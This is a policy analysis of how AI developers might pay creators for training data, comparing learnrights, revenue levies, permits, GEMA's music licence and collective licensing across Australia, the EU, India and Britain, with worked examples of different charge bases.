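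The learnright closely resembles the race field offence in New South Wales. Like that offence, it would prohibit a use without permission, whatever the courts decide about copying. Justice Dixon's objection in the Victoria Park case, that judges protect only recognised categories of property, does not apply to a statute that creates a new category.

A learnright differs from the betting scheme in who would issue the licences. A bookmaker needs one approval for all the state's thoroughbred races, whereas learnrights would belong to millions of people. Pasquale and colleagues expect reasonable market prices, because AI can learn from many sources and no single owner could demand an excessive price. That is probably right, but for the same reason most owners would have little bargaining power on their own. A learnright would be worth most to large publishers and record labels, and to anyone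 who could bargain as part of a group.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as learning. A right confined to training would not cover retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to answer a question, although that use may cost a news publisher more than training does. If a learnright could be enforced only where training takes place, developers could avoid it by training abroad, as they can with British copyright. To prevent this, it would need a rule like that of New South Wales, which applied its offence to publication in Australia "or elsewhere", or that of the EU, which restricted the sale of models.

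### Payment without a power to refuse

Senftleben, by contrast, argues that a duty to check opt-outs, list sources and pay before training begins is likely to hinder AI development, and he doubts that it would bring individual authors much money. He would leave training free of these obligations and require payment when a company brings a generative AI product to market.

A charge on AI products would be similar to the British levy, which bookmakers owe because of what they sell to British customers, not because they need racing's consent. It would likewise apply to developers wherever they trained their models, and could be collected without establishing what was in the training data.

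Senftleben supports payment partly because AI systems learned from human work and may now take its market. He also argues that human art matters to society in ways that machine output does not, because artists experience the social conditions they criticise and can suggest how to change them. He thinks, too, that artists can break with the past, while AI systems remain tied to the works they learned from. Basing a permanent law on this last claim is risky, because the claim would fail if AI systems became more original.

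Displacement is a firmer reason for payment, but the money would go to different people than under copyright. An illustrator whose drawings were never in a training set may lose commissions to an image generator, while the heirs of a writer whose forgotten manual was in one may lose nothing. If the purpose is to compensate for lost sales or keep people in creative work, a levy on products can pay the illustrator, whereas a licence fee for training would go to the heirs. A legislature has to decide what the payment is for before it can say who is entitled to it.

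Pasquale and Sun propose both a levy and a way for owners to object. A central authority would charge AI providers, starting with the largest, and pay the owners of works used without a licence. Owners who did not want their work used could document that a provider had infringed their copyright and then demand that it remove the work from its databases. Pasquale and Sun defend the levy partly as a protection for AI itself, which they compare to a parasite that depends on its host. If cheap output drives out writers and artists, they argue, developers will run short of good new material.

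Their opt-out would be weaker than it looks because a creator would have to document infringement by companies that often keep their training data secret. If a court had ruled that training was fair use, there might be no infringement to document. Deleting a novel from a database also does not delete what a finished model learned from it. The levy is more robust, although paying the owners of works "used" still requires somebody to find out which works those were. The HBLB doesn't have to do this because it spends the betting levy on racing in general.

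A levy that simply follows copyright can also pay the wrong people, because many creators sign their copyright over to a publisher or record label. McNamara (2026) reports in *Urgent calls from creatives for AI protection under copyright* that the Australian union MEAA, which represents journalists, actors and other creative workers, has asked for a right to payment that its members could not sign away, including for AI uses. This would give creators their own claim, much as the American racing statute lets owners and trainers bargain for a share instead of leaving everything to the racetrack.

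### Australia rejects an exception and looks for an alternative

Australia has had to consider almost all of these grounds within about a year. It has no broad fair use defence, so copying works there for AI training without permission will usually infringe copyright. AI companies want to build large data centres in the country and train models in them. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception (*Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). Her department began to consult on licensing instead, and the options included a statutory licence, licensing through a collecting society and voluntary agreements (Milicevic and Giles, 2025, *Copyright and AI*).

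Rightsholders disagreed on whether the law needed to change. The Copyright Agency (2025), which represents authors, publishers and visual artists, said it knew of no market failure in licensing text and images. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, wanted reform because smaller copyright holders had poor access to licensing. It supported extended collective licensing, which lets a society license the work of people who are not its members.

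The music licensing body APRA AMCOS complained that no major AI platform had asked for an Australian licence in four years. A simpler explanation than bad faith is that the companies were training in other countries, where an Australian licence was of no use to them. They had a reason to seek one only if they moved training to Australia, and they could make that move depend on a change in the law.

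The companies say the obstacle is practical. Hamilton Locke reports that Anthropic had not asked for an exemption from copyright, but had said it could not efficiently find and license the many small rightsholders. In mid-2026, however, Australasian Lawyer's *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* reported that AI companies had offered annual payments into a fund for creatives, along with data centre investments worth tens of billions, in return for a text and data mining exemption. Anthropic declined to comment on the negotiations.

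Josephine Johnston, chief executive of the Copyright Agency, objected that a fund would leave creators dependent on "the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse". The objection is sound for a voluntary fund, as Britain's experience with offshore bookmakers suggests, but weaker for one that the law requires developers to pay into at a fixed rate.

### The Good Ancestors permit and fund

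Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, proposed a scheme with two separate parts, which its chief executive described in *The Strategist* in June 2026. A company that wanted to train AI in Australia could apply for a permit. It would pay the government a fee, respect opt-outs by Australian rightsholders, and meet the government's expectations for data centres and other national-interest conditions. In return, it would get legal certainty that copyright did not restrict its training, and government help connecting new buildings to power more quickly.

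The second part is a fund for creators and rightsholders, which the government could model on the Public Lending Right. That scheme suits the displacement argument well because it already pays Australian authors and publishers for sales they lose to library lending, and the payment does not depend on libraries asking permission to lend.

Good Ancestors would keep the fund separate from the permits so that the government can charge developers without first working out whose work is in each dataset, which it sees as the problem that has held up Britain. It argues that existing licences would not be enough, because a developer could sign every available agreement and still face claims from rightsholders it could not identify, many of them overseas. A permit would not allow anyone to bypass a paywall, so publishers could still sell access to the material behind it.

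The argument about unidentifiable owners is the best reason for some kind of legal intervention, and Australian rightsholders have not really answered it. But with the fee separated from the fund, the money would go into the government's general revenue, and nothing in the outline obliges a future government to pass it on. British law, by contrast, limits what the HBLB can spend the levy on. Creators would want a similar guarantee before accepting a permit scheme and giving up the right to sue.

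The permit fee also falls on the wrong activity if the aim is a steady income for creators. It applies to training in Australia, so a company that trains elsewhere and sells to customers in Sydney pays nothing. Good Ancestors says that companies could choose the United States, Canada or Japan, so the fee cannot exceed what they gain by training in Australia rather than in the next best country. A charge on sales to Australian customers would not have that limit, because a developer could avoid it only by leaving the market. Good Ancestors could fairly reply that the permit is also meant to bring data centres to Australia, which a charge on sales would not do.

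An opt-out for Australians only has another problem. If a developer used the permit to train on works whose European owners had opted out, the AI Act would stop it selling the resulting model in the EU, even if Australian law allowed the training.

### The national framework and the leaked options

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national AI framework and promised legislation in early 2027. He said that artists must control the use of their work in training, including the price, and that "anything less, is theft". Taken literally, this rules out a statutory licence, because artists cannot control the price if they have no right to refuse. But Hamilton Locke lists statutory licensing among the three models still under consideration at the time.

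Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, read the speech as a decision to require a licence in every case. He also wrote that such a rule would not help First Nations communities. These communities often hold songs, stories and knowledge collectively and pass them between generations, while copyright assumes an identifiable author and a fixed work. A payment based on copyright would usually leave them out, and so would a learnright if only copyright holders could own one. A levy could include them, because the legislature can name any beneficiary.

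Two months after the speech, the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options from the documents. Under the first, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected. Under the second, it would make agreements with rightsholder organisations and collecting societies, which could also give access to the work of non-members in the same industry. With either option, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. Australasian Lawyer's later *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) describes the choice as one between a minimum number of agreements and contributions to a central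 fund.

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Under the first option, that is accurate for creators who aren't covered by the deals. Once a developer had paid a few large publishers, it could use everyone else's unprotected work for nothing, and the people least able to negotiate would supply most of the material. The second option is better for them because an organisation would bargain over their work, though they would have to trust it to pass on their share.

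Other proposals followed. In October, UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presented a framework that its supporters say would improve creators' position without trying to reverse the changes AI has brought. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a parliamentary committee it understood the government to be considering a conditional approval, "close to a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached".

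The committee published its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. One recommendation is for the government to make it "easier and fairer" for rightsholders and creators to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for breaking the rules (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators’ work*). In others, the committee calls for transparency about training data. It wanted to strengthen copyright and keep Australia attractive to AI investors, but did not say how the payment should work. APRA AMCOS, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

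### Giving up a right that racing never had

British racing had no established right to stop bookmakers using its races, so any payment from the levy was a gain. Australian creators already have a right to refuse the use of their work, at least where the copying happens in Australia, and a statutory licence would replace that right with a claim to money. The same scheme could therefore leave Australian authors worse off, while American authors could be better off because two American judges have already allowed training on books without payment.

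The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of rightsholder groups from film, music, publishing and other industries, made this case to Albanese in November. It argued that owners can get a fair price only if they can reject a bad offer, and that developers would stop negotiating voluntary licences once they had a cheaper legal alternative. It also said that a fund reserved for Australians would break a trade agreement with the United States, which requires each country to treat the other's rightsholders no worse than its own. Both points deserve weight. A statutory price becomes a ceiling in practice, since no developer will pay more for the same permission. A fund like the Public Lending Right, which pays national authors, would need careful design if it replaced a right that foreigners also held.

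The coalition also claimed that there was no market failure to correct. That claim is less convincing for creators whom developers cannot find or who have too little work to justify a negotiation. But developers do not necessarily want a statutory licence either. When India considered one for AI training, it met opposition from the technology sector and the American government as well as from creators, and the plan stalled.

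Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, wants the government to require commercial negotiations or leave disputes to the courts. He led the work on an earlier law that pushed Google and Meta into paying Australian news companies about A$1 billion. Sims noted that supermarkets, Spotify and Netflix routinely deal with large numbers of suppliers. The comparison is only partly fair, because a supermarket's suppliers choose to offer it their goods, while many people do not know their work is in a training set. Spotify also relies on a statutory licence in the United States for the songs it streams. Sims said the law on AI training appeared to have the same effect in Australia as in America, which is hard to reconcile with the fair use rulings of 2025.

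His constitutional warning is more serious. The Australian government must provide "just terms" when it acquires property, and Sims suggested that overseas rightsholders could challenge the proposals on this basis. Betfair and Sportsbet relied on a different rule. Copyright owners would have a more direct complaint, that they had lost an existing property right. The complaint might still fail. In 2012 the High Court of Australia rejected tobacco companies' claim that plain packaging had taken their trade marks, because nobody else had gained any property from the law. Copyright owners would have a stronger case because AI developers would gain the use of their works, but a court would also consider the payment and the opt-out offered in return.

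None of the Australian options deals clearly with training that has already happened. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. The Copyright Agency is separately seeking compensation for Australian works that developers used in other countries. Bansal observes that payment schemes and lawsuits conflict, since creators accept training in return for payment under a scheme, but argue in a lawsuit that it should not have happened without their consent. Morrow points out that removing the works from existing models would mean rebuilding the models from scratch. A permit or training licence would raise nothing from those models unless the developer trained again, whereas a levy on sales would collect from them as soon as the law took effect.

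## Setting the charge: revenue shares, levies and flat fees for AI

A law that makes AI companies pay has to define what it charges for, set a rate and specify who collects the money. The rates under discussion in 2026 run from 1 to 30 per cent. They are closer than they look because each is a percentage of something different.

### Six possible bases

In tax law, the base is the quantity to which a rate applies. Betting laws use turnover or gross profit as the base. An AI law has more options, and under any of them a developer can reduce its bill without using fewer creators' works.

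| Base | What it measures | How a developer could reduce it | Who pays little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | All sales, wherever the customer is | Moving the AI business into a separate company | Developers with small sales overall |
| Revenue in one country | Sales to customers there | Bundling AI with other products, or booking sales abroad | Free services, and companies that run models only for themselves |
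| Profit | Income left after costs | Paying high prices to a sister company | Developers that make a loss |
| Training compute | The amount of calculation used in training | Building on a model that someone else trained | Efficient developers |
| Volume of output | Text, pictures or music produced | Packing several answers into one | Expensive services with few users |
| Flat permit fee | Only whether a company takes part | Sharing one permit across a group | The largest developers, relative to their size |

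The choice of base also affects how companies behave. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on the electricity data centres use encourages them to use less, whereas a tax on the capacity they reserve encourages steadier demand. By the same reasoning, a charge on training compute would encourage developers to train more efficiently, but not to copy fewer books. A developer that found a way to train with less compute would owe less for the same works.

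A flat fee is one way to price a permit like the one proposed for Australia. It is the simplest charge to collect and the hardest on small companies. A €2 million permit would cost a developer with sales of €200 million 1 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with sales of €4 million half of its revenue.

A charge on profit follows ability to pay, as the British betting levy does, which may make it seem the fairest base. But the levy applies to gross profit, and a developer has much more control over its profit after all costs. It can reduce that profit by spending heavily on research or by paying another company in its group a generous price for computing. It could also owe nothing for years because it was losing money, even while its products took work from illustrators.

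Revenue is harder to hide, but a charge on it needs a rule for AI sold as part of something else. Suppose an office software company adds an AI assistant and raises its monthly price from €10 to €12. The AI revenue could be the extra €2 or some larger part of the €12. If the company adds the assistant without raising the price, it could say it has no AI revenue. An AI law could give free use a notional price, as British betting law does for free bets, but unlike a free bet, a free AI answer has no face value on which to base that price.

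### A share of European sales

In March 2026 Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, called for a levy on the revenue of all commercial providers of AI models in Europe, including Mistral. His article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, says the levy should reflect their use of content publicly available online. AFP reports that Mistral suggested a rate of 1 to 1.5 per cent, a figure it got from the company's head of external affairs. Electron Libre's *Mistral proposes a fund for culture* gives 3 to 5 per cent, but this is less well supported. At the rate AFP reports, every €1 billion of revenue would yield between €10 million and €15 million.

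The money would go into a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Companies that paid would be safe from legal claims over training on material accessible on the web, and could still make direct agreements with the owners of other data. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports Mensch's argument that European developers were at a disadvantage against American and Chinese companies working under looser copyright rules. A levy on everyone who sells in Europe would narrow that gap.

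Mistral also had a more immediate reason to want legal protection. A month earlier, the French news site Mediapart had accused it of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter*. Mistral replied that it respected opt-outs, but that people had copied some popular works online so often that it was difficult to exclude them completely. Mistral's interest in protection is a reason to treat 1 to 1.5 per cent as an opening offer from a company that would pay the levy, though not a reason to reject the levy itself.

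Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, published a more detailed scheme in November 2026 after consulting Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs. In Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a company owes money if it commercially supplies access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. The charge is

charge = r × revenue from supplying model access in the EU

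where r is a percentage that the outline leaves open. The money goes into a single EU fund. In return, owners of publicly available works can no longer opt out of training. They can keep a work out of the scheme only by putting it behind a paywall or some other barrier, in which case a developer needs a licence. The scheme does not cover the use of works to answer a particular question, so a news publisher could still charge separately when a chatbot looks up its articles.

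Mistral's plan would create a fund to invest in new work, but people whose existing work was used to train a model would have no personal claim. Open Future proposes giving creators and rightsholders a legal claim to payment, which they could not sign away and could collect only through a collecting society. It argues that individual licences cannot serve this purpose because they are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders.

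No such levy exists yet. The European Commission opened a consultation on copyright and AI in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that 11 governments were pressing the Commission to legislate. Three days later, *15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen* (2026) put the number at 15. In December, Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026) reported that 13 countries wanted AI companies to pay creators. The Commission may publish draft legislation in the first half of 2027.

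### A share of sales everywhere

An Indian government committee proposed a much wider base for the charge in December 2025. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025) explains that a developer would pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide gross revenue to a new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. An official quoted by LexisNexis confirmed that payment would begin only when the developer commercialised its system. A research group with nothing to sell would therefore not have to pay, but creators might wait years for payment from a company that trains a system long before selling it.

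A developer cannot reduce its worldwide revenue by booking Indian sales in Singapore, but worldwide revenue has no fixed relation to the Indian market. If a share s of a developer's sales comes from India, a charge at rate r on worldwide revenue equals r/s of its Indian revenue. At a rate of 1 per cent, a company that sells only in India pays 1 per cent of its Indian revenue, while one that makes 2 per cent of its sales there pays 50 per cent and might do better to leave the country.

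Charges on worldwide revenue also add up if other countries copy them. Ten countries that each took 1 per cent of worldwide revenue would take 10 per cent in total. If each took 1 per cent of its own national sales instead, the total could never exceed 1 per cent of worldwide revenue.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, objected in its *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) that the charge would penalise Indian start-ups for succeeding abroad and encourage them to move. Moving would help them only if the law did not apply to foreign companies selling in India, but then the largest developers would escape the charge. A charge on Indian sales would avoid both problems.

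In the European Parliament, the German member Axel Voss suggested an interim charge of 5 to 7 per cent of global revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* asked whose revenue he meant, and from what activity. The answer would greatly change the charge for a company that also sells phones or advertising. The Parliament's legal affairs committee later rejected flat-rate licences for training, according to IP and Legal Filings' *European Parliament Rejects Flat-Rate AI Training Licenses*. Many creators and publishers had complained that a single fee ignored differences in the value of their works.

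The Indian scheme is not law either, and the 1957 Copyright Act still applies. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* notes that Nasscom, a technology industry body on the committee, dissented and preferred a text and data mining exception with an opt-out.

### Thirty per cent for music

In September 2024 GEMA, the German collecting society that sued OpenAI over song lyrics, introduced a licence for generative AI. GEMA's *Two components* sets the price at 30 per cent of a provider's net income from its model or system, including subscriptions. Services that earn little or nothing pay a minimum based on the amount of output. The licence covers providers operating in the German market, wherever they trained their models.

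GEMA's rate is at least twenty times Mistral's, but a music generator needs music much more than a general chatbot does, and competes with it directly. If 5 per cent of a chatbot's revenue came from producing music, GEMA's 30 per cent of that part would be 1.5 per cent of the total, the same as Mistral's upper figure. Mistral's levy would also have to cover books, news, pictures and film, so it is still much cheaper.

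A high rate is also harder to sustain if several groups of rightsholders ask for it. GEMA represents composers, lyricists and music publishers. If record companies also demanded 30 per cent for their recordings, a music service would owe 60 per cent before covering its computing costs.

Any contract needs to define "net income" precisely. Accountants often use the term to mean profit, but GEMA describes a share in subscription fees and other revenue, which suggests receipts with only certain deductions. A music service with receipts of €10 million and costs of €12 million would owe €3 million if the share applied to receipts, but only the minimum if it applied to profit.

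The second part of the licence covers later uses of AI-generated songs, such as playing them as background music or putting them on a streaming platform. GEMA wants rightsholders to receive at least as much as they would for music made entirely by people. A café could then not avoid royalties by switching to AI music, so this part addresses displacement more directly than the 30 per cent does. GEMA has a separate licence for AI tools that analyse or transcribe music, which it says do not compete with the works used to train them.

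GEMA's licence is the only one of these schemes that a developer can sign now, but a developer that believes it needs no permission has little reason to sign. The 30 per cent rate is GEMA's asking price, so it does not show what a court would award or what a reluctant buyer would pay.

### Charging for training and for output

*Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (Javanshir, Sackley and Irvine, 2026), a proposal from the University of Southampton, would make commercial AI training without a licence an infringement of British copyright. Large developers could make their own agreements with rightsholders or pay a levy for the works they had not licensed. One part would be due at each "major training event", and the other would depend on high-volume output or the revenue from it.

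Their example, which includes no prices, is a company that builds a music generator. The company pays when it first trains the model, and the amount depends on factors such as computing power, the size of the dataset and the model's abilities. Six months later it trains the model further on recent British releases and pays again. Once customers start generating songs, it also pays according to the volume and commercial value of the output.

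Charging twice makes it harder for a company to avoid payment by rearranging its business. A company that gives its music generator away to attract advertising still owes money for the output. But a training event counts as major only if it "materially improves capability or commercial performance", and a developer that updates its model in many small steps could argue that none of them does. The reduction for licensed works is also hard to calculate, because a company might have licensed only a tenth of its songs but most of the famous ones.

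Germany wants to charge for AI output that competes with human work, according to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026). It sent the proposal to the European Commission on 27 November 2026. The government is concerned, for example, about AI answers to news questions so complete that readers never visit the publisher's site. Rightsholders who allowed training without restrictions would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those who opted out could negotiate for themselves.

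This base would follow displacement more closely than any of the six in the table, but it is also the hardest to measure. The same summary of an article may lead one reader to visit the site and another to skip it, and the developer's records would show the same answer in both cases. The German paper leaves open how to calculate the fee and who decides whether an output competes.

The Southampton scheme is an academic proposal, and the British government said in August 2026 that it was not yet ready to change copyright law.

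### One developer under three charges

Suppose a developer earns €200 million a year selling an AI assistant in one country. It spends €120 million on the computers that answer customers' questions and €110 million on research, staff and marketing, so it loses €30 million. Its customers receive 5 billion answers, many of them through a free version.

A levy of 1.5 per cent of national revenue costs this developer €3 million. A levy of 10 per cent of profit raises nothing because the developer makes no profit. A charge of €1 per thousand answers raises €5 million. The table shows how the results change if the developer has lower total costs but the same revenue and output.

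| Total costs | Profit before the charge | 1.5% of national revenue | 10% of profit | €1 per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €230 million | Loss of €30 million | €3 million | Nothing | €5 million |
| €194 million | €6 million | €3 million (50% of profit) | €0.6 million | €5 million (83% of profit) |
| €120 million | €80 million | €3 million (4% of profit) | €8 million | €5 million (6% of profit) |

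The revenue charge is the same in every row, but it takes half the profit of the developer with a 3 per cent margin and hardly affects the one with a 40 per cent margin. Turnover fees had the same effect on betting exchanges. The charge per answer is even heavier for the thin-margin developer, and it would rise if the developer attracted more users who brought in no money.

The closest equivalent of the British betting levy would be a charge on revenue minus the cost of running the model. In the loss-making case, that is €200 million minus €120 million, so a 10 per cent charge would raise €8 million. The charge would still raise money from a company that loses money because it spends heavily on research, and it would be lighter than a revenue charge for a company that pays most of its income to another company for computing. However, running costs would be much harder to check than the winnings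 a bookmaker pays its customers, because some developers own their data centres and can choose what to charge themselves.

A revenue charge can also count the same money twice. Suppose a developer sells €10 million of model access to an app company, which sells €12 million of subscriptions. If each pays 1.5 per cent of its revenue, together they pay €330,000, or 2.75 per cent of what the customers spent. The app company pays €180,000 of that, or 9 per cent of the €2 million it has left after paying for the model. An AI law could let the app company deduct what it pays to a developer that has already paid the levy, much as Racing NSW lets bookmakers deduct bets they place with other approved operators.

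For a first scheme, national revenue seems the most practical of these bases. It is easier to audit than profit and does not require a rule for how many AI answers equal one song. The rate would have to stay low, or the law would need an allowance for small companies like the one in the British levy. An allowance would not help a large company with thin margins, so the law would still need a deduction for payments to other levy payers.

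### Who would set the rate

The most definite figures so far come from interested parties, since Mistral would pay the levy it proposes and GEMA would receive its proposed 30 per cent. In India, a government-appointed body would set the rate. The Takshashila Institution objected that one body cannot replace the process by which buyers and sellers find a price. This objection is serious where a market exists, as it does for news archives and large book catalogues. It is weaker for the millions of photographs and blog posts that nobody has ever licensed for training, because they have no market price.

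Under the Southampton plan, a trust would both negotiate rates and distribute the money, although the plan's example describes payment as non-negotiable. The trustees would owe a duty to creators. A separate body would audit developers, which guards against false reporting but not against a rate that favours one side. In 1969, Elystan Morgan also worried that the rate of the British betting levy could favour one side.

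CEPA, a policy institute, recommends an independent EU authority, which would be better placed to set the charge. The authority would make sure that creators received a fair share, and the payments could change with the market. CEPA would base payments on the actual or potential economic value of the works, but this is difficult to establish when a model learns from all of them together.

An economic study for the European Parliament (2025) argues that copyright exists to encourage future work, not to insure the income from existing work. On that view, the authority should ask what payment would keep new works coming. It could test a proposed rate against that purpose, but would still need a way to work out the rate.

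A fixed rate, like that of the British levy, would spare developers and creators an annual dispute. But British law allowed seven years before a review, which is too long for AI because companies' sales and costs change quickly. Reviewing the rate every two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

### Models trained abroad or given away

Wyber (2026) wrote *Apply AI?* for Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns on copyright for libraries and researchers. The paper points out that most training relevant to copyright takes place outside Europe. A charge on European training would therefore miss most of it. The proposals from Open Future and Mistral avoid this by charging for sales in Europe.

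A levy on sales does not require judges to extend copyright to training done abroad, and waiting for them to do so would be risky. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case before the European Court of Justice, Advocate General Szpunar advised in November 2026 that the questions about training were hypothetical. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the judges agree, they can decide the case without ruling on training.

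It depends on a way to make foreign companies pay. Britain can threaten to revoke an offshore bookmaker's gambling licence, but in most countries an AI developer does not need a licence to sell subscriptions. Javanshir and colleagues would therefore require companies to register AI systems offered at scale in the UK. A company that did not pay could face fines, exclusion from government contracts and restrictions on the platforms that distribute its product. These measures would work best against large companies with offices, business customers and public contracts in the UK. A small foreign website could ignore them, much as unlicensed betting sites do.

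In 25 of the 27 EU countries, companies that make, import or sell devices such as phones and hard drives, including foreign manufacturers, pay a levy to compensate rightsholders for customers' private copies. *A statutory compensation model for AI training* (Madera, 2025) proposes adapting this system to AI because it is relatively easy to run. The comparison supports charging whoever puts a product on the market. But a phone usually has an importer or shop that the authorities can charge, while a customer can buy an AI subscription directly from a company with no presence in the country. The levies' rates and rules also differ widely between countries, a problem that a single EU charge would avoid.

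Open-weight models create another gap because anyone can download their published weights and run them, often without paying. Open Future would exempt the development and release of models under open-source licences, but a company that supplied such a model commercially would owe the levy. A cloud business that sold access to the model would therefore have to pay even if the original developer earned nothing. Open Future acknowledges that the boundary for open models still needs work.

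A levy on sales would miss an advertising agency that downloads an open-weight image model, runs it on its own computers and stops hiring illustrators, because the agency hasn't bought access from anyone. The illustrators lose the same work as if the agency had subscribed to a commercial service. A high levy would encourage more companies to run models themselves. The Southampton proposal's charge on large-scale commercial output could reach some of these companies, but only if the law treated their internal use as a commercial service and the authorities could find out how much they produced.

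### The case against any levy

Many rightsholders dislike a levy because it removes their right to refuse. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* calls Mistral's plan "less a peace treaty than a compulsory purchase order". Electron Libre reports that the French music society Sacem welcomed the idea cautiously, while producers wanted voluntary licences.

The best answer to objections to a levy is that it also reaches developers who will not buy a licence. The Dutch language model GPT-NL uses only licensed material, but Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* points out that such agreements bring in money only from developers who choose to make them, whereas a levy reaches everyone who sells in the market, including the companies with the highest revenue. An owner with a paywall and a valuable archive may still do better negotiating alone, but a blogger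 whose posts are free to read probably will not.

There is also a legal objection under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its author. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that a statutory licence for almost any work might be too broad to meet these conditions. In his November opinion, Advocate General Szpunar considered similar conditions and concluded that they did not require a different interpretation of the EU's text and data mining exception. That exception pays authors nothing, so it should be easier to show that a paid licence does not harm them unreasonably. But the exception lets commercial rightsholders opt out, and Open Future's scheme would not. His opinion also does not bind the court.

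Opponents who side with developers argue that payment is impractical. ITIF, an American technology think tank, says in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that nobody can identify all the owners in a dataset of hundreds of billions of words and pay them in proportion to their contributions. This is a strong argument against paying each owner an exact share, but a government could still collect a percentage of developers' revenue.

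In *The Battle for Data*, a study for the Lisbon Council that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) sees a direct trade-off between easy access to training data and direct benefits for data owners. He asks whether strengthening creators' position is worth sacrificing much of the economic gain from AI, and considers the EU's opt-out a balanced approach. The trade-off is real for a rule that requires a licence for every work, but much weaker for a low levy that gives developers more data than they can use under the opt-out. Developers would pay the levy but gain access, and the harm to innovation would depend mainly on the rate.

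Some critics accept collecting the money. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a levy for a general fund to support open information, with no right to payment for copyright owners. The organisation publishes free licences for sharing work and wants freely available material to be sustainable. Its plan could help people who share their work without asking for royalties, but would offer little to a novelist who wants payment for a particular book.

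The tax-design objections are harder to dismiss. Faivre and Cen, who support taxing AI, warn of measurement problems, movement to other countries and harm to innovation, and note that it is hard to define what makes a product AI. Even with a clear definition, a revenue levy charges a program that sorts invoices at the same rate as one that replaces illustrators. A legislature could set a higher rate for products that compete with creative work, but companies would then argue over which products qualified.

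An AI developer may pass the cost of a levy on to its customers. A 1.5 per cent levy on a €20 monthly subscription comes to 30 cents. If the developer raises its price by that amount, its customers pay for the creators' fund, and some of them will be writers and illustrators who use AI in their own work.

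## Licensing through a collective body

A public body can collect a levy from AI developers without knowing whose work they used. A licence is harder to sell because the seller needs authority from the owners of the works it covers. Radio stations have long bought licences from collecting societies so that they can play thousands of songs without contacting the songwriters. Several societies now want to license AI training in the same way, but no large developer appears to have signed up to one of their schemes.

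### From mandate to payout

The owner of a song or book gives the society a mandate, a contract that authorises it to license particular uses. The society publishes a tariff, or price list, and sells licences on those terms. Its customers pay and report which works they used. The society then deducts its running costs and pays the rest to the owners under fixed rules. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) explains that without such a body, each use of a song, film clip or article would require direct negotiation with every owner.

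If a music society collects €10 million and spends €1.5 million on administration, it has €8.5 million to distribute. A song that accounted for one in every 100,000 plays earns €85. The society can calculate this because radio stations keep records of what they play. An AI developer can list the files in its training set, but the list does not show how much the model learned from each one, and many of the files don't name an owner.

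The mandate also has to cover the specific use. Text societies first offered AI licences to ordinary businesses, not to developers. Since May 2025 the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), the British society for published text, has let staff at licensed firms paste articles into AI tools. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* notes that the permission applies only if the tool does not train on the pasted text. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, found similar limits in the licences of the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Agency in Australia. A developer could not rely on any of these licences to train a model.

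### Owners who never joined

A voluntary licence covers only the works of people who have joined the society. Under extended collective licensing, the society can also license works of the same kind by non-members, unless they opt out. Under mandatory collective management, owners keep the exclusive right but only the society can exercise it, so an owner cannot individually agree to a deal or refuse one. The society can still refuse to license a developer, whereas nobody can refuse under a statutory licence. Wolters Kluwer considers this difference important when judging how much freedom each system takes from authors.

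Extended licensing began in Sweden in the early 1960s to address the "outsider problem", the growing number of rights owners who belonged to no collecting society. Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024) stresses that Nordic societies formed and made agreements with users before the law extended those agreements to outsiders. Societies exist for AI training too, but they have made very few agreements, so legislators would have little to extend yet.

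Since 2019 EU law has allowed member states to introduce extended licences where individual permission is "typically onerous and impractical". Spain was the first to try, with a draft decree for generative AI that it published in November 2024 and withdrew two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft would have given developers ten working days to stop using the work of anyone who opted out, but it did not specify how they could remove that work from a finished model.

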